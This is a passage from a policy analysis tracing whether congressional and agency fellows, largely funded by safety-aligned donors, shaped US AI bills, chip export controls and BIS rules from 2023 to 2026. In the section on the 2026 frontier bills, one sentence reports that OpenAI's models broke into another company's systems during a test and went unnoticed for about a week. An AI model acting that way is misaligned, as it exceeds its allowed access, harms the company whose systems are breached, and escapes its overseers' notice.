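Even with full records, there would be little text to trace, because the framework was a one-page outline and Blumenthal and Hawley had not yet written the definitions a bill needs.

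The two senators introduced a full bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The bill still required government involvement before release, but through testing instead of a licence. The fellow Politico described had probably left by then, since a second year-long term would usually have ended well before that. If so, the fellow could have affected the bill only through memos or habits of thought that stayed in the office. Neither senator's office has published evidence of this.

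The case that Open Philanthropy influenced licensing is somewhat stronger than the case that the fellow did. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI in the same month the researcher sent his email. RAND says its funders don't influence its analysis. If the grant did help spread the idea, funding a think tank accomplished more here than funding a fellow.

### The Insight Forums and the roadmap

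While Blumenthal and Hawley worked on licensing, Schumer's group tried to build support for AI legislation across the whole Senate. It held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. Each brought in more than 20 outside experts, compared with about three witnesses at an ordinary committee hearing (Wagstaff, 2025). The subjects included jobs, elections, copyright, national security and what Wagstaff calls "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 the four senators published their conclusions as a roadmap.

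Politico identified two Horizon fellows, one working for Rounds and one for Heinrich, in photographs of the September forum. They had a good opportunity to influence the process, because Rounds and Heinrich were two of its four organisers. Someone in their position could recommend experts, summarise the discussion and draft parts of the roadmap. If they had started that summer, a twelve-month placement would have lasted until shortly after the roadmap was published. But the photographs show only that they attended one meeting.

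The four senators would very likely have produced something similar without the fellows. Heinrich co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Horizon existed, and Rounds later became its co-chair, according to the Senate AI Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*. Young had led negotiations on the CHIPS and Science Act. Two of Schumer's permanent staff, his national security adviser and his economic policy director, ran much of the effort. The group also heard from outsiders in hundreds of meetings besides the forums, according to the Senate AI Working Group's press release, *Over The Past Year, Young, Schumer, Rounds, & Heinrich Reveal Bipartisan Roadmap*.

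Some of the roadmap's content is older than the Horizon fellowship, so no Horizon fellow can have originated it. One example is the priority of funding the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for academic researchers. Congress had ordered a plan for this resource in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which the House Science Committee's long-serving Democratic aide helped to draft.

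Fellows are more likely to have influenced the passages on future dangers. In the roadmap, the senators ask committees to define artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and to consider when the government should require tests before a model's release. Many Horizon fellows know these subjects well. But the language could also have come from the forum the senators devoted to these subjects, or from Altman, RAND and others, who had spent the year warning Congress about advanced AI. The senators have not published earlier drafts, which would show whether the language appeared after that forum or after a fellow's memo.

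Those passages had no legal force, however they got in. The Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mostly "encourages" committees and agencies to act, and leaves the bills to committees. A fellow in Heinrich's or Rounds's office could have changed the law through the roadmap only if a committee had turned a passage into a bill and both chambers had passed it. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without regulating AI.

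### An AI bill that a fellow helped start

The best-documented case of a fellow influencing an AI bill is the Consumers LEARN AI Act. Wagstaff, an AAAS fellow who spent a year in Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes drawing up a list of ideas for AI legislation, which Kelly commented on and prioritized. Wagstaff and colleagues then developed one of the ideas into the bill. It would have the Commerce Department write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and run a public campaign in several languages. People would learn what AI can and can't do, and how to use it for tasks such as managing their money.

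Kelly and Rounds introduced the bill on 30 July 2024, about 11 months after the fellow moved to Washington. A House version followed in September. In May 2025, after the fellow had left, senators reintroduced the bill, combined with another on AI education.

Unlike the accounts of Horizon's fellows, this one gives the order of events. The list came before Kelly chose, so the fellow probably did more than write up a decision the senator had already made. The account's main weakness is that it comes from the fellow, and Kelly's office didn't respond when Bordelon asked about its AAAS fellow. The slides reproduce the first page of the bill, which carries the initials of the Senate's Legislative Counsel, so the fellow probably didn't write the text alone.

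Kelly's office also probably would not have had a comparable person without this placement. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, suggested the AI group to the head of AAAS in July 2023, and AAAS organised it within two months. Mundie said the next class would otherwise have started in September 2024. Kelly had introduced the bill by then. The office might still have found a TechCongress fellow or taken one of AAAS's ordinary fellows, but it would not easily have found an AI specialist at such short notice.

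Safety-aligned funders may deserve a small part of the credit. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 from leftover general funds to help start the group, roughly the cost of one of its six fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together paid about 35 percent. Still, a campaign to teach consumers about AI is only distantly related to the catastrophic risks that concern Horizon's main donor, and Wagstaff's February 2026 list of enacted AI measures doesn't include the campaign.

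### What became law

Congress has enacted many AI provisions since 2023, most of them small parts of larger laws. Wagstaff's list, which runs to early 2026, includes these:

| Law | What it does about AI |
|---|---|
| NDAA for fiscal year 2024 | Sets up a trial of AI for aerial refuelling, rewards for finding flaws in the Pentagon's AI, and a prize for watermarking technology |
| FAA Reauthorization Act | Promotes AI for airport efficiency, safety and training air traffic controllers |
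| Fire Grants and Safety Act | Orders an assessment of AI for inspecting nuclear reactors |
| DETECT Fentanyl and Xylazine Act | Allows the use of AI to detect new drugs |
| NDAA for fiscal year 2025 | Creates AI research programmes and supports AI education and the use of AI in audits |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and makes platforms remove them within 48 hours of a request |
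| One Big Beautiful Bill Act | Pays for AI in drones, defence audits and research |
| GENIUS Act | Covers AI for detecting money laundering |
| NDAA for fiscal year 2026 | Creates Pentagon bodies to assess AI models, test them and reduce future risks, and bans the use of DeepSeek's AI |

Of these laws, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act imposes much on private companies, and it regulates images rather than AI models. None requires a licence for advanced AI or a safety test before release.

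A fellow's best chance of changing the law may be a small provision in the NDAA. The enacted provision that most closely matches a Horizon host's bill is in the NDAA for 2024. The American Institute of Physics profile *Mike Rounds* lists the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act among the senator's bills. Introduced in October 2023, the bill called for "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws, for AI that the Pentagon uses. The NDAA, which became law that December, created one such programme.

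Rounds had a Horizon fellow that autumn, so the fellow could have been involved. But the Pentagon had run bug bounties for ordinary software since 2016, and extending them to AI didn't require a machine learning expert. Axios identified Rounds's national security adviser, who had worked for him since 2015, as his lead on AI. A fellow may well have helped define which AI models the programme covers, which would be a real contribution, but there is no public evidence of it.

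It is hard even to identify the member responsible for the other defence provisions, because the Armed Services Committees write most of the NDAA and combine members' proposals into one text. Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* (2025) found considerable overlap between the two committees' AI provisions for fiscal year 2026, on subjects such as missile defence, data centres and cybersecurity. An idea that appears in both chambers' texts is more likely to have come from the Pentagon, a lobbyist or contact between committee staffs than from a fellow in one senator's office.

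TechCongress has placed fellows with about 20 committees and subcommittees, but its list of past hosts doesn't include the House or Senate Armed Services Committee. Its fellows would therefore usually have had to influence the NDAA through a member's personal office. Permanent staff can do this too. Axios reported that an aide to the vice chair of the House Armed Services Committee had helped write a bipartisan bill on military autonomous systems.

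Of the provisions for fiscal year 2026, the steering committee on future AI is the closest to the interests of safety-aligned funders. That doesn't show that a fellow suggested it, because the Pentagon has its own reasons to prepare for more capable AI. The provision would be a good subject for process tracing, since it is specific and recent enough for the people involved to remember where it came from.

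Fellows could also influence AI policy through spending laws. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) describes the instructions to agencies about AI that came with a package the House passed on 3 February 2026. For example, the Federal Communications Commission had to brief Congress on AI-generated robocalls within 60 days, and the Treasury had to report on its use of AI against money laundering within 270 days. Staff can add such instructions without a separate bill, so a fellow in the right office could do it quite easily. Outsiders would find the fellow's role nearly impossible to trace, because the instructions don't name the members who asked for them.

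The NDAA for fiscal year 2027 was not yet law at the start of December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. That version would create a programme for reporting failures and security flaws in the Pentagon's AI. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* traces the proposal to the committee's technology subcommittee. Neither article mentions a fellow. In the Senate, an attempt to begin debate failed on 14 July. By mid-October the Senate's Armed Services Committee had approved a text, but the full Senate had not (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In late November members were still negotiating additions, including limits on chip exports.

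### The frontier bills of 2026

General regulation of advanced AI came back to the House in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a nearly 270-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, to write plans for handling a new model's risks before releasing it and to report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, it would also protect whistleblowers and provide for studying AI's effect on jobs.

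A text this long has many definitions that a fellow could have influenced, and fellows have worked in offices connected to it. TechCongress lists Trahan's office as a past host but gives no date. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee, on which both Obernolte and Trahan sit, has had a Horizon AI fellow. That fellow started directly after an undergraduate degree in economics. A recent graduate can do useful work on a bill, but is less likely to supply technical definitions that no one else in the office could have written.

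No published account links a particular fellow to the draft. Transformer discussed it in an article that also covered Horizon and TechCongress, but did not mention a fellow working on it. That omission is slightly more informative than it would be in an ordinary news story, but the article was about Congress's general lack of expertise, not about who wrote the draft. There is also no documented role for a fellow in the AI Kill Switch Act from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. In both cases, evidence is lacking mostly because so little has been reported about the drafting.

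There is more evidence of other influences. By 10 June a dozen congressional aides had taken a trip to Austin, Texas, paid for by a technology industry nonprofit, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia and Samsung. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the aides included staff for co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force and for an important AI subcommittee. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Neither the trip nor a fellow's placement proves influence, but the trip shows that fellows' advice was competing with well-funded alternatives.

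Events probably mattered more. In September ten representatives, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation quickly. Their letter cited recent safety incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI took about a week to notice. Members could see on their own that this was alarming, but they may have needed a fellow to explain what a reporting rule should cover.

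Trahan and Obernolte also worked on the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was still rewriting the bill at the end of November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, require more incident reporting, and make companies disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors.

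None of the frontier bills appears to have become law by 1 December 2026, and any that fail to pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Trahan's rewrite would still be one of the better bills to study for a fellow's influence. Its new provisions were added within a few months, researchers can compare them with an earlier text, and most of the staff who negotiated them still work in Congress.

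## What did fellows change in bills on AI chip exports?

Companies need permission from the US government to sell advanced AI chips to China. Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI want the government to refuse permission, so a fellow who helped tighten chip export controls might have done what some of Horizon's donors hoped for. The Washington Examiner identified two Horizon fellows in Congress in positions related to chip exports. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and the other for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls in the House. A third fellow studied chip exports at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences.

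### What the GAIN AI Act required

On 2 September 2025 Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, submitted the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the Senate's NDAA for fiscal year 2026. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), a company that wanted to sell an advanced chip to China would have had to:

1. announce the planned sale to American buyers, with the price and quantity
2. give them at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms
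3. put any American who asked ahead of the Chinese customer
4. certify that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, that it didn't expect the sale to cause a backlog or use up production capacity, and that it wasn't offering foreigners better terms.

Commerce would have had to refuse a licence to any company that didn't provide the certificate. The same rules would have applied to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to countries that host, or intend to host, those countries' military or intelligence bases. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* puts the total at about two dozen countries.

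The bill covered any chip that met one of three tests. The first two used total processing performance, Commerce's measure of computing power, and performance density, which is roughly that figure divided by the chip's area. A chip met the first test with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and the second with at least 1,600 and 3.2. The third test measured how fast the chip moves data, regardless of its computing power. A chip met it with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, an interconnect bandwidth (the speed of links to other chips) of at least 1,100, or a sum of at least 1,700.

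The third test matters because a chip that computes fairly slowly can still run language models well if it reads its memory quickly. A chip with a performance of 2,000 and a density of 2 would fail the first two tests, but the bill would still cover it if its memory bandwidth were 1,400 or more. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, the bill covered Nvidia's H20 because of thresholds such as memory bandwidth. The Trump administration had just decided to let China buy that chip.

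The Senate passed its defence bill with the amendment in October 2025, by 77 votes to 20, MeriTalk reported. The House version had no such provision. On 6 November Banks also introduced GAIN as a separate bill. *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act*, a press release from his office, lists Warren, Tom Cotton, Chuck Schumer, Dave McCormick and Chris Coons as original cosponsors.

Despite that support, the defence bill that President Trump signed on 18 December did not include GAIN. Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign to remove it, with White House backing, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) explains that the new law did restrict American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies, so Congress was willing to act against China's technology sector, but not by limiting Nvidia's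 sales. Any contribution a fellow made to GAIN changed no chip export law in 2025.

### Did the fellow in Banks's office shape it?

The fellow may have left Banks's office before it wrote GAIN. The Washington Examiner reports that the office hosted the fellow before it drafted the bill, while it was writing letters with Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. It doesn't report when the fellow left. A twelve-month placement that began in the summer of 2024 would have ended at about the time the office was writing the bill. One that began later, or ran for a second term, could have lasted through the drafting.

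Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and Horizon gave only its general reply that host offices direct fellows' work. The fellow's placement is documented, but no one who worked on the bill has publicly said that the fellow influenced it. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows disagree about export controls, so the funder's views are a poor guide to what the fellow wanted.

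Banks had his own reasons to introduce the bill. A National Review article that Senator Jim Banks's office (2025) reposted that September calls him one of the leading China hawks in Congress and mentions several earlier bills against the Chinese Communist Party's influence. He also sits on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. This explains why he wanted a chip bill, but not why he chose a right of first refusal. If one of his bills or memos had proposed putting American buyers first before the fellow's placement began, the fellow could not have been the source of that idea.

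The ban on better terms for foreign customers could have come from Warren's staff instead. Warren was the senior Democrat on the same committee, and the ban fits her long-standing interest in companies with too much market power. The drafts the two offices exchanged would show who first proposed it. If the first draft came from Warren's office, Banks's fellow at most edited it.

The fellow is more likely to have worked on the letters about Nvidia than on the bill. The TechCongress fellows Shorr interviewed named letters far more often than bills. The letters could still have led to the bill if the two offices learned to work together through them. A memo from the fellow suggesting that Banks approach Warren would be good evidence of this, but nobody has published one.

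The government's decision on Nvidia's H20 chip better explains the timing of the GAIN bill. The administration had planned to block sales of the chip but dropped the plan after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump at his Florida club. Transformer describes the bill as an attempt to deal with that decision. An office that wanted to respond didn't need a technologist to know the H20 mattered, but somebody had to work out which numerical thresholds would cover the chip.

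A fellow could most plausibly have made a difference by setting those numbers. The figures in the first two tests match thresholds that Commerce had used since 2023, so anyone familiar with the rules could have copied them. The bandwidth figures are more useful for tracing the fellow's influence. If they appear in an earlier Commerce document or think tank paper, the office probably took them from there, but if they first appear in one of the fellow's memos, the fellow probably chose them.

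The wording also suggests more than one person wrote the text. Its opening statement of policy, which is not binding, urges Commerce to deny licences for chips with a "total processing power" of 4,800 or more. The binding sections use the correct term, "total processing performance". Someone who knew the export rules well probably wrote the definitions, and someone who knew them less well or was more rushed probably wrote the opening. The expert could have been the fellow, one of Warren's aides, a lawyer in Legislative Counsel or an outside specialist.

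Advocacy groups had such specialists. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation defended the bill to Transformer. McGrail argued that Nvidia makes its chips for China and the US in the same factories from the same components, so it could make more for the US instead. The bill opens with a similar argument about production capacity. But McGrail spoke after the text was public, so the resemblance doesn't show that his group helped write it. An email from an advocacy group with the wording attached, sent before September, would show that the group had helped.

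American buyers' complaints about shortages are less likely to have prompted the bill. According to the bill's text, these buyers were waiting "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips. But Banks and Warren had already written the text by early September, when Transformer says there were rumours that Nvidia had sold out. Huang seemed to confirm the rumours when he told investors that "everything is sold out", though Nvidia later said he had meant cloud rentals, not chip sales. The rumours probably did more to help the bill in the Senate than to create it.

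However, chip buyers could have complained to senators in private. When Transformer wrote about GAIN that autumn, no leading AI developer had published a formal statement on it. MacKenzie said companies wanting Nvidia's chips had reason to keep quiet, because Nvidia could move them "to the back of the line". Shortages would be a stronger explanation if start-ups or universities had written to Banks before September.

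Nvidia's lobbying explains why GAIN failed. The company complained that the bill would affect "any industry that uses mainstream computing chips". The September text had no exception for chips meant for uses other than data centers, but the separate bill in November exempted those "not designed or marketed for data centers", according to ExecutiveGov. The exemption looks like a response to Nvidia's complaint, but either a lobbyist or a fellow who understood the chip market could have drafted it.

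GAIN would very probably have existed without the fellow. Two senators were already pressing Nvidia about China, and the government had just given them a reason to write a bill. The fellow may have improved the definition of an advanced chip, but no public evidence suggests it was the fellow rather than Warren's staff or an outside expert. TechCongress has placed fellows with other Republican senators, including Mike Rounds and Eric Schmitt, so Banks might also have found another technologist.

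### The House Foreign Affairs Committee

The committee's fellow is harder to connect to a particular bill. Horizon credits her with "supporting export controls" in its profile but names no legislation, and it isn't clear when she served. Open Philanthropy lists nobody at the committee in the first class (2022), so she probably arrived in the summer of 2023 or later.

By then the committee was already working on export controls. In May 2023 its oversight subcommittee, chaired by Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, held a hearing titled *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*. The witnesses included a former Commerce official (Nikakhtar, 2023). In January 2024 the full committee's chair, Michael McCaul, published a report on the bureau, in which the committee called the unimpeded transfer of American technology one of the largest contributors to China's rise as a scientific power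 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). The fellow may have helped with the report, but the committee's interest in export controls almost certainly predated the fellow's involvement.

Few offices had a better chance than the committee of finding a replacement for a Horizon fellow. Before she could have arrived, it already had a TechCongress fellow, a molecular biologist who covered biotechnology, China and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Meet the June 2022 Fellows*. In 2025 the committee hired another TechCongress fellow as a permanent aide for emerging technology export controls, according to *From Fellows to Staffers* (TechCongress, 2025). In 2026 it took a third to work on export controls and semiconductors, while a fourth worked on AI and semiconductor policy for the House's committee on competition with China.

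In 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have made it easier for the president to restrict exports of AI models rather than chips. Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs* lists McCaul, John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild as the bill's authors. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi led the China committee, so its staff could have written the bill. A Horizon fellow could have helped with the definition of a controlled AI model, and the dates may fit, but there is no other evidence that she did. The bill did not become law.

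In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its main chip bill, Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would tighten controls on advanced chips and give Congress more oversight of their export, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). Mast objected to selling chips to Alibaba and Tencent, which he described as Chinese military companies in w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*.

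The 2026 TechCongress fellows can't have shaped the version that the committee approved, because they arrived in Washington only that January and had to finish orientation before starting work. The Horizon fellow's placement had ended by the time the Washington Examiner wrote about her. She had an offer to continue working in government, but if she took a job with the committee, any work she did on the bill was as regular staff. The 2025 TechCongress fellow had also joined the permanent staff by December.

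Outsiders also pressed for the bill. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee a week before the vote that AI would determine who leads in "virtually all technologies, military and commercial". He chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank whose advocacy arm, FDD Action (2026), supported the bill.

ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, shared a post claiming that former Obama and Biden staffers and "Never Trumpers" were orchestrating the bill. The post is weak evidence about who wrote the bill, since opponents have a reason to exaggerate outside influence, but even this hostile account didn't mention fellows.

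In April the committee took up 15 export control bills in one session, and FDD Action had urged members to support all of them. One was the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of the machines that make chips. The House Select Committee on China had recommended it in a report the week before, according to that committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Another, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report export violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed both bills, as Rocco announced in *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*.

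The committee's 2026 TechCongress fellow had probably been there for about two months by then and had a portfolio that covered the subject, so some involvement is likely. The fellow could have prepared members for the session, compared the bills or suggested amendments, but TechCongress doesn't credit the fellow with any specific change.

### The Nvidia scandal and the 2027 defence bill

Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version of AI OVERWATCH at the end of April 2026, with Warren and Cotton among the cosponsors, according to his office (2026). In July his office described new provisions that would require Commerce to certify to Congress that exports of less advanced AI chips would not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity. This is similar to GAIN's fourth step, except that the government would make the certification instead of the seller. If Banks's fellow did suggest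 the original certificate, part of that idea was still being proposed after the placement ended.

The bills' chances improved sharply in the autumn. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. Lau and colleagues recount that Mast meanwhile released records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then.

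Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include AI OVERWATCH, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Congress had not passed the package by the following day, but Eastland reported that Scott's approval had greatly increased the odds that all three bills would become law.

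A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got GAIN removed at the same stage. Fellows worked in Congress in both years, so their presence doesn't explain the different result. The scandal explains it much better. The midterms may also have helped, since Democrats won both chambers in November and could have passed their own restrictions in the new Congress.

Members had introduced all three bills before the scandal began, and Eastland's sources said the final negotiations changed them very little, so the scandal can't explain what was in them. But it made any earlier contribution more valuable. If the chance that a provision takes effect rises from 0.05 to 0.9 in the illustrative formula, a placement's effect becomes 18 times as large, even though the fellow has done nothing more.

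A technologist could have influenced several details of the negotiated terms. AI OVERWATCH would stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres, a provision McCormick backed. Lau and colleagues describe the bill's revised sales ban as permanent, while Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies from servicing restricted chipmaking machines in China, but the current version would allow it with American permission.

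The Chip Security Act is perhaps the best example of a bill where technical advice could matter. It would have Commerce require a way to track exported chips or monitor the inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. A fellow who knew how data centres work could have told a member whether to believe this, but no public account mentions a fellow advising anyone on it. Shortly before Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its software, which can locate chips. That makes the earlier objection look overstated, though software that customers agree to run may be easier to get round than the bill's supporters want.

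### How strong is the case for each bill?

| Bill | Fellow's documented connection | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Horizon fellow in Banks's office shortly before the drafting, and perhaps during it | May have influenced the chip definitions; very unlikely to have caused the bill |
| ENFORCE Act | Horizon fellow at House Foreign Affairs, dates unclear | Possible influence on definitions, with no direct evidence |
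| AI OVERWATCH Act | A former TechCongress fellow on the committee's permanent staff | Some involvement as an employee is plausible; no sign that a serving fellow shaped the committee's text |
| MATCH Act and Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | TechCongress fellow covering export controls at the committee during the April session | Involvement likely, effect unknown |
| Chip Security Act | None reported | No case for a fellow's influence on present evidence |

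## What did fellows and seconded experts change inside federal agencies?

Congress has left most decisions about AI chip exports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can tighten or loosen its rules without a vote in Congress. A fellow at BIS therefore works much closer to the writing of binding rules than a fellow in a senator's office. But the public record on agency fellows mostly lists the offices that hosted them and includes very little about what they wrote.

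### Where the fellows worked

By October 2023, Politico had found fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Founders Pledge adds the Departments of Commerce and Health and Human Services. Horizon listed an Energy Department office among past hosts in its call for the 2026 class, and the 2027 call, which Binghamton University reposted, includes DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University lists a Horizon biosecurity fellow in a Pentagon health policy office.

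| Host | Office, where public | Subject of the work, where public |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Policy office (2022 class); health readiness policy; DARPA | Biosecurity, in the health office |
| Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2022 class) | Not public |
| State | Not public | Not public |
| Commerce | Bureau of Industry and Security | Export controls, AI and biological risks |
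| Energy | Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Not public |
| Health and Human Services | Not public (2022 class) | Not public |
| White House | Not public | Not public |

Horizon doesn't publish how many of its fellows have worked in the executive branch. It had made about 80 placements by early 2026. If agencies took the same share of those as they did of the first class, about 16 fellows have worked in agencies or the White House. The number could be much higher, because the Washington Examiner counted 15 congressional placements, which leaves about 65 for the executive branch and think tanks together.

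These fellows are easy to confuse with officials who came to government from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Jason Matheny, for example, was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and later became head of RAND. In the White House he was a senior official with his own authority, whereas a fellow normally advises someone who has it. Crediting his decisions to the fellowship would greatly exaggerate what fellows did.

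GovAI, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy has also funded, says in *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* that its alumni, affiliates and staff have worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office. It doesn't say who paid them, so they don't belong in a count of fellows.

### The data scientist at the export control bureau

The best-documented agency fellow was a data scientist at BIS. According to the Washington Examiner, which relied on Horizon's profile of him, he researched whether export controls could reduce the "converged" risks of AI and biology. An AI model trained on genetic or protein data might one day help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. The government could try to prevent this by restricting exports of the chips used to train such a model, the model itself, the lab machines that produce its training data, or the machines that make DNA to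 order.

BIS issued two relevant rules in January 2025, during President Biden's last days in office. The larger one, the AI diffusion rule, limited chip exports to most of the world and put controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The other required licences for some advanced laboratory equipment, including machines that measure the properties of individual cells and machines that analyse proteins. The bureau said one reason was that this equipment can generate data suitable for training biological AI models.

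The laboratory equipment rule is the natural place to look for the fellow's influence because it closely matches his subject. But the Washington Examiner doesn't say when he worked at BIS, so he may not have been there when staff drafted the rule. Even if he was, the bureau had other reasons to write it. In 2018 Congress had told Commerce to identify emerging technologies that might need export controls, and BIS's first request for public comment that year listed both biotechnology and AI. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI then treated the combination as a special danger. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

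The bureau may therefore have asked the fellow to study a question it was already working on. Horizon says that host offices direct fellows' work, which makes this more likely. He could still have influenced the answer, for example by showing that one type of machine produced much more useful training data than another. He might also have concluded that export controls would do little good. In that case, his main effect could have been to persuade BIS not to write a rule, which would be almost impossible to detect from outside.

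BIS's published rules list an official who can answer questions, but not their drafters. To connect the fellow to the rule, a researcher would need something like a memo from him recommending particular machines before the bureau's own engineers proposed them. A public records request might produce one.

Horizon's fellows were not a source of the bureau's best-known controls on AI chips, those of October 2022, because none of the first class went to Commerce. Matheny claimed some influence for RAND on the stricter version of October 2023, telling an internal RAND meeting that month that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and a White House action expected the following week. He had reason to be generous about his own organisation's work, and an analysis can inform a rule without changing it. But he made a first-hand claim of influence on export controls, and nobody has published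 one for the BIS fellow.

The fellow later received an offer to continue working in government, though the Washington Examiner doesn't report whether it came from BIS or whether he accepted. The offer suggests that an employer thought he was good at the job, which is some evidence that his work was useful. It also suggests that the government had a vacancy and the money to fill it. If both were at BIS, the bureau might have been able to hire an analyst to do the same work without Horizon.

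### How a fellow's idea becomes a rule

An export rule has to satisfy many people before BIS can publish it. Suppose a fellow proposes controlling a new type of DNA-making machine:

1. The bureau's engineers and licensing officers turn the proposal into a technical definition that exporters can apply.
2. Lawyers check that the law permits the control and that the wording is enforceable.
3. Commerce's political appointees decide whether the administration wants the rule at all.
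4. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy comment on the draft. Defense might want a broader definition, while State might worry about an ally whose companies sell the machine.
5. The White House budget office reviews the rule and may send it to other agencies for further comment.

Officials call the last two stages interagency clearance. If the fellow's definition had an 80 percent chance of getting through each of the five stages intact, it would survive all of them about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). The 80 percent is hypothetical, and a definition that angered someone important would be much less likely to survive.

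Clearance also gives influence to fellows in other departments. A fellow at State, for example, could point out that a definition in Commerce's draft would cover ordinary hospital equipment. Since any department can hold up a draft, a fellow can probably remove a bad clause more easily than add a good one. The published text doesn't show this kind of contribution, though the department's written comments would.

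A rule that clears these stages is very likely to take effect, unlike a typical bill. BIS can usually skip the public comment period that precedes most federal regulations, but a new administration can undo an export rule just as quickly. Guidance is even easier to withdraw because it doesn't bind companies.

An agency may also lose its place in the process. In mid-2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on AI security and a companion memorandum on AI in national security. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes how the work was divided. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which has only a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting of the order. David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, reportedly had an earlier version delayed. The final order gave the Treasury a leading role in a classified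 test of AI models' hacking abilities and in a voluntary system for sharing new models with the government. Six months earlier, the Treasury had done very little on AI policy. The order required only consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI centre already tested such models.

A fellow who joined the Treasury at the start of 2026 would have gained influence by luck, and one at NIST would have lost some. A placement of only a year or two would have left little time to move to another agency.

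### NIST and its AI institute

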